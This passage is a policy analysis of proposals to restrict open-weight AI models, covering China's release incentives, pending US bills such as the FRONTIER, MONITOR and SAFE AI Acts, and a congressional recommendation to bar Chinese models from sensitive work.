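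Restricting open-weight models could also hurt cybersecurity defenders. Stout argues that free models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect phishing or review security logs on billions of devices, because few people will pay $200 a month for each device. Simple tasks like these may not need a frontier model, so a limit on only the most capable open-weight models might not affect them. It would still hurt defenders who need a strong model that won't refuse their requests, as Hugging Face did.

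Some proposals call for assessing each model before its weights are released. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, with stricter requirements for more capable models. AI Frontiers opposes keeping open models behind the frontier but would, if necessary, accept required outside testing and a documented release decision. The two sides therefore agree more about testing than about what should happen when a model fails. Neither approach affects models people have already downloaded, and an American rule would not bind a developer that releases its weights from Beijing.

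Stout would rather make it harder to copy closed models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If companies caught such accounts sooner, future open-weight models might improve more slowly. But the extra checks could annoy honest customers, and they wouldn't slow developers who make progress on their own.

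### Will China keep releasing open-weight models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government may have more influence over the supply of substitutes than Congress does. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Many observers took this as a commitment to open weights.

Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi also called for keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase about openness comes from a 2017 plan that predates modern language models. On this reading, China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

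China has good reasons to continue its open releases. They spread Chinese technology around the world, attract investors and talent, and undercut American companies' high prices. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve all their users.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to stop the releases for fear of dissidents using the models, as foreigners often predict, since the government already monitors the internet closely and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. An attack on Chinese interests using an open-weight model seems a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen, thinks China might conclude, as the United States did about Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release.

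Access to Chinese models may be starting to tighten. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Commercial pressure could also limit access. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a wide range of Chinese developers with uncertain long-term business models, and some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

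If developers stopped releasing open models, people could still use the ones already published, but those would fall further behind closed models each month. Restrictions on closed models would then be less likely to backfire when they target dangers that only the newest models pose. If only overseas access to new open models were restricted, hackers in China could keep using them while defenders elsewhere could not.

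### What current American rules and bills cover

An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Congress is also considering three major bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover open-weight models? | Does it cover foreign models? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Does not restrict them once released | Only if the developer volunteers |
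| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes, above a computing threshold | Apparently yes, if the developer does business with the United States |
| MONITOR Act | Not established | Not established |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Not established | Not established |
| House chairmen's recommendation | Chinese ones, in certain uses | Chinese ones, in certain uses |

The White House does not plan to publish its voluntary AI framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after release. Chinese developers have little reason to take part. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the arrangement could give Chinese open-weight companies a "boost".

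That boost is probably small if reviews are quick. According to Lawfare, the executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before release. If every review delayed a release by the full 30 days, a closed model's six-month lead over open-weight models would shrink to five months. Customers could keep using older closed models in the meantime. The boost would be larger if the government used a review to block a model indefinitely.

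The original *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, does not exempt open-weight models in its definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. Releasing a model's weights can also count as a substantial modification. The bill applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would seem to include a Chinese developer with American customers, but an American agency would struggle to make a company in Beijing comply.

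The bill's duties depend on computing power and money, not on how dangerous a model is. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that any developer above the computing threshold would have to report on its models and on incidents. It would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A startup that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a closed one, could escape most of these duties. The bill would let the government raise the thresholds by regulation but doesn't give it the power to lower them, even though better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

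The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in sources other than AI models of this kind. So a company could not use that exception by arguing that a free Chinese open-weight model already gives the same instructions.

The revised FRONTIER Act may define some of these terms differently. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. They do not say whether any of the three covers open-weight or foreign models. This coverage matters more for the other two bills because their requirements are stricter.

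The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. If it applied only to closed American models, users could turn to new, unapproved Chinese ones while they waited. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability covered downloaded copies, American companies might stop publishing weights, since they can't control how people use them. People who wanted to download a model would then have mainly Chinese ones to choose from.

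Timing is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, by then they would match closed models that don't exist today.

### Barring Chinese models from sensitive work

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also recommend an American open-weight program and an "AI bill of materials", a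 record of which models a product contains.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks. An AI model may be even harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. A bill of materials would make removal easier, as long as suppliers know and report where their models came from.

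This proposal restricts what is usually the substitute, so most users who switched would probably choose something safer. A contractor that gave up DeepSeek might move to Claude or an American open-weight model such as Beam. The relative harm in the break-even formula would then be below 1, so switching alone could not make the restriction backfire.

The restriction could still do harm if it led users to go without AI. The chairmen themselves found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. If prices rose, a small water utility might stop using AI to check its software for flaws. Others might secretly keep using the Chinese model. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower initial cost.

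The recommendation would also leave most uses unrestricted. DoorDash could keep a Chinese model for customer service, and hackers could still download one. Barring Chinese models from sensitive work could reduce the risk of hidden flaws and of dependence on China, but it would hardly affect the misuse people fear when users leave closed models.
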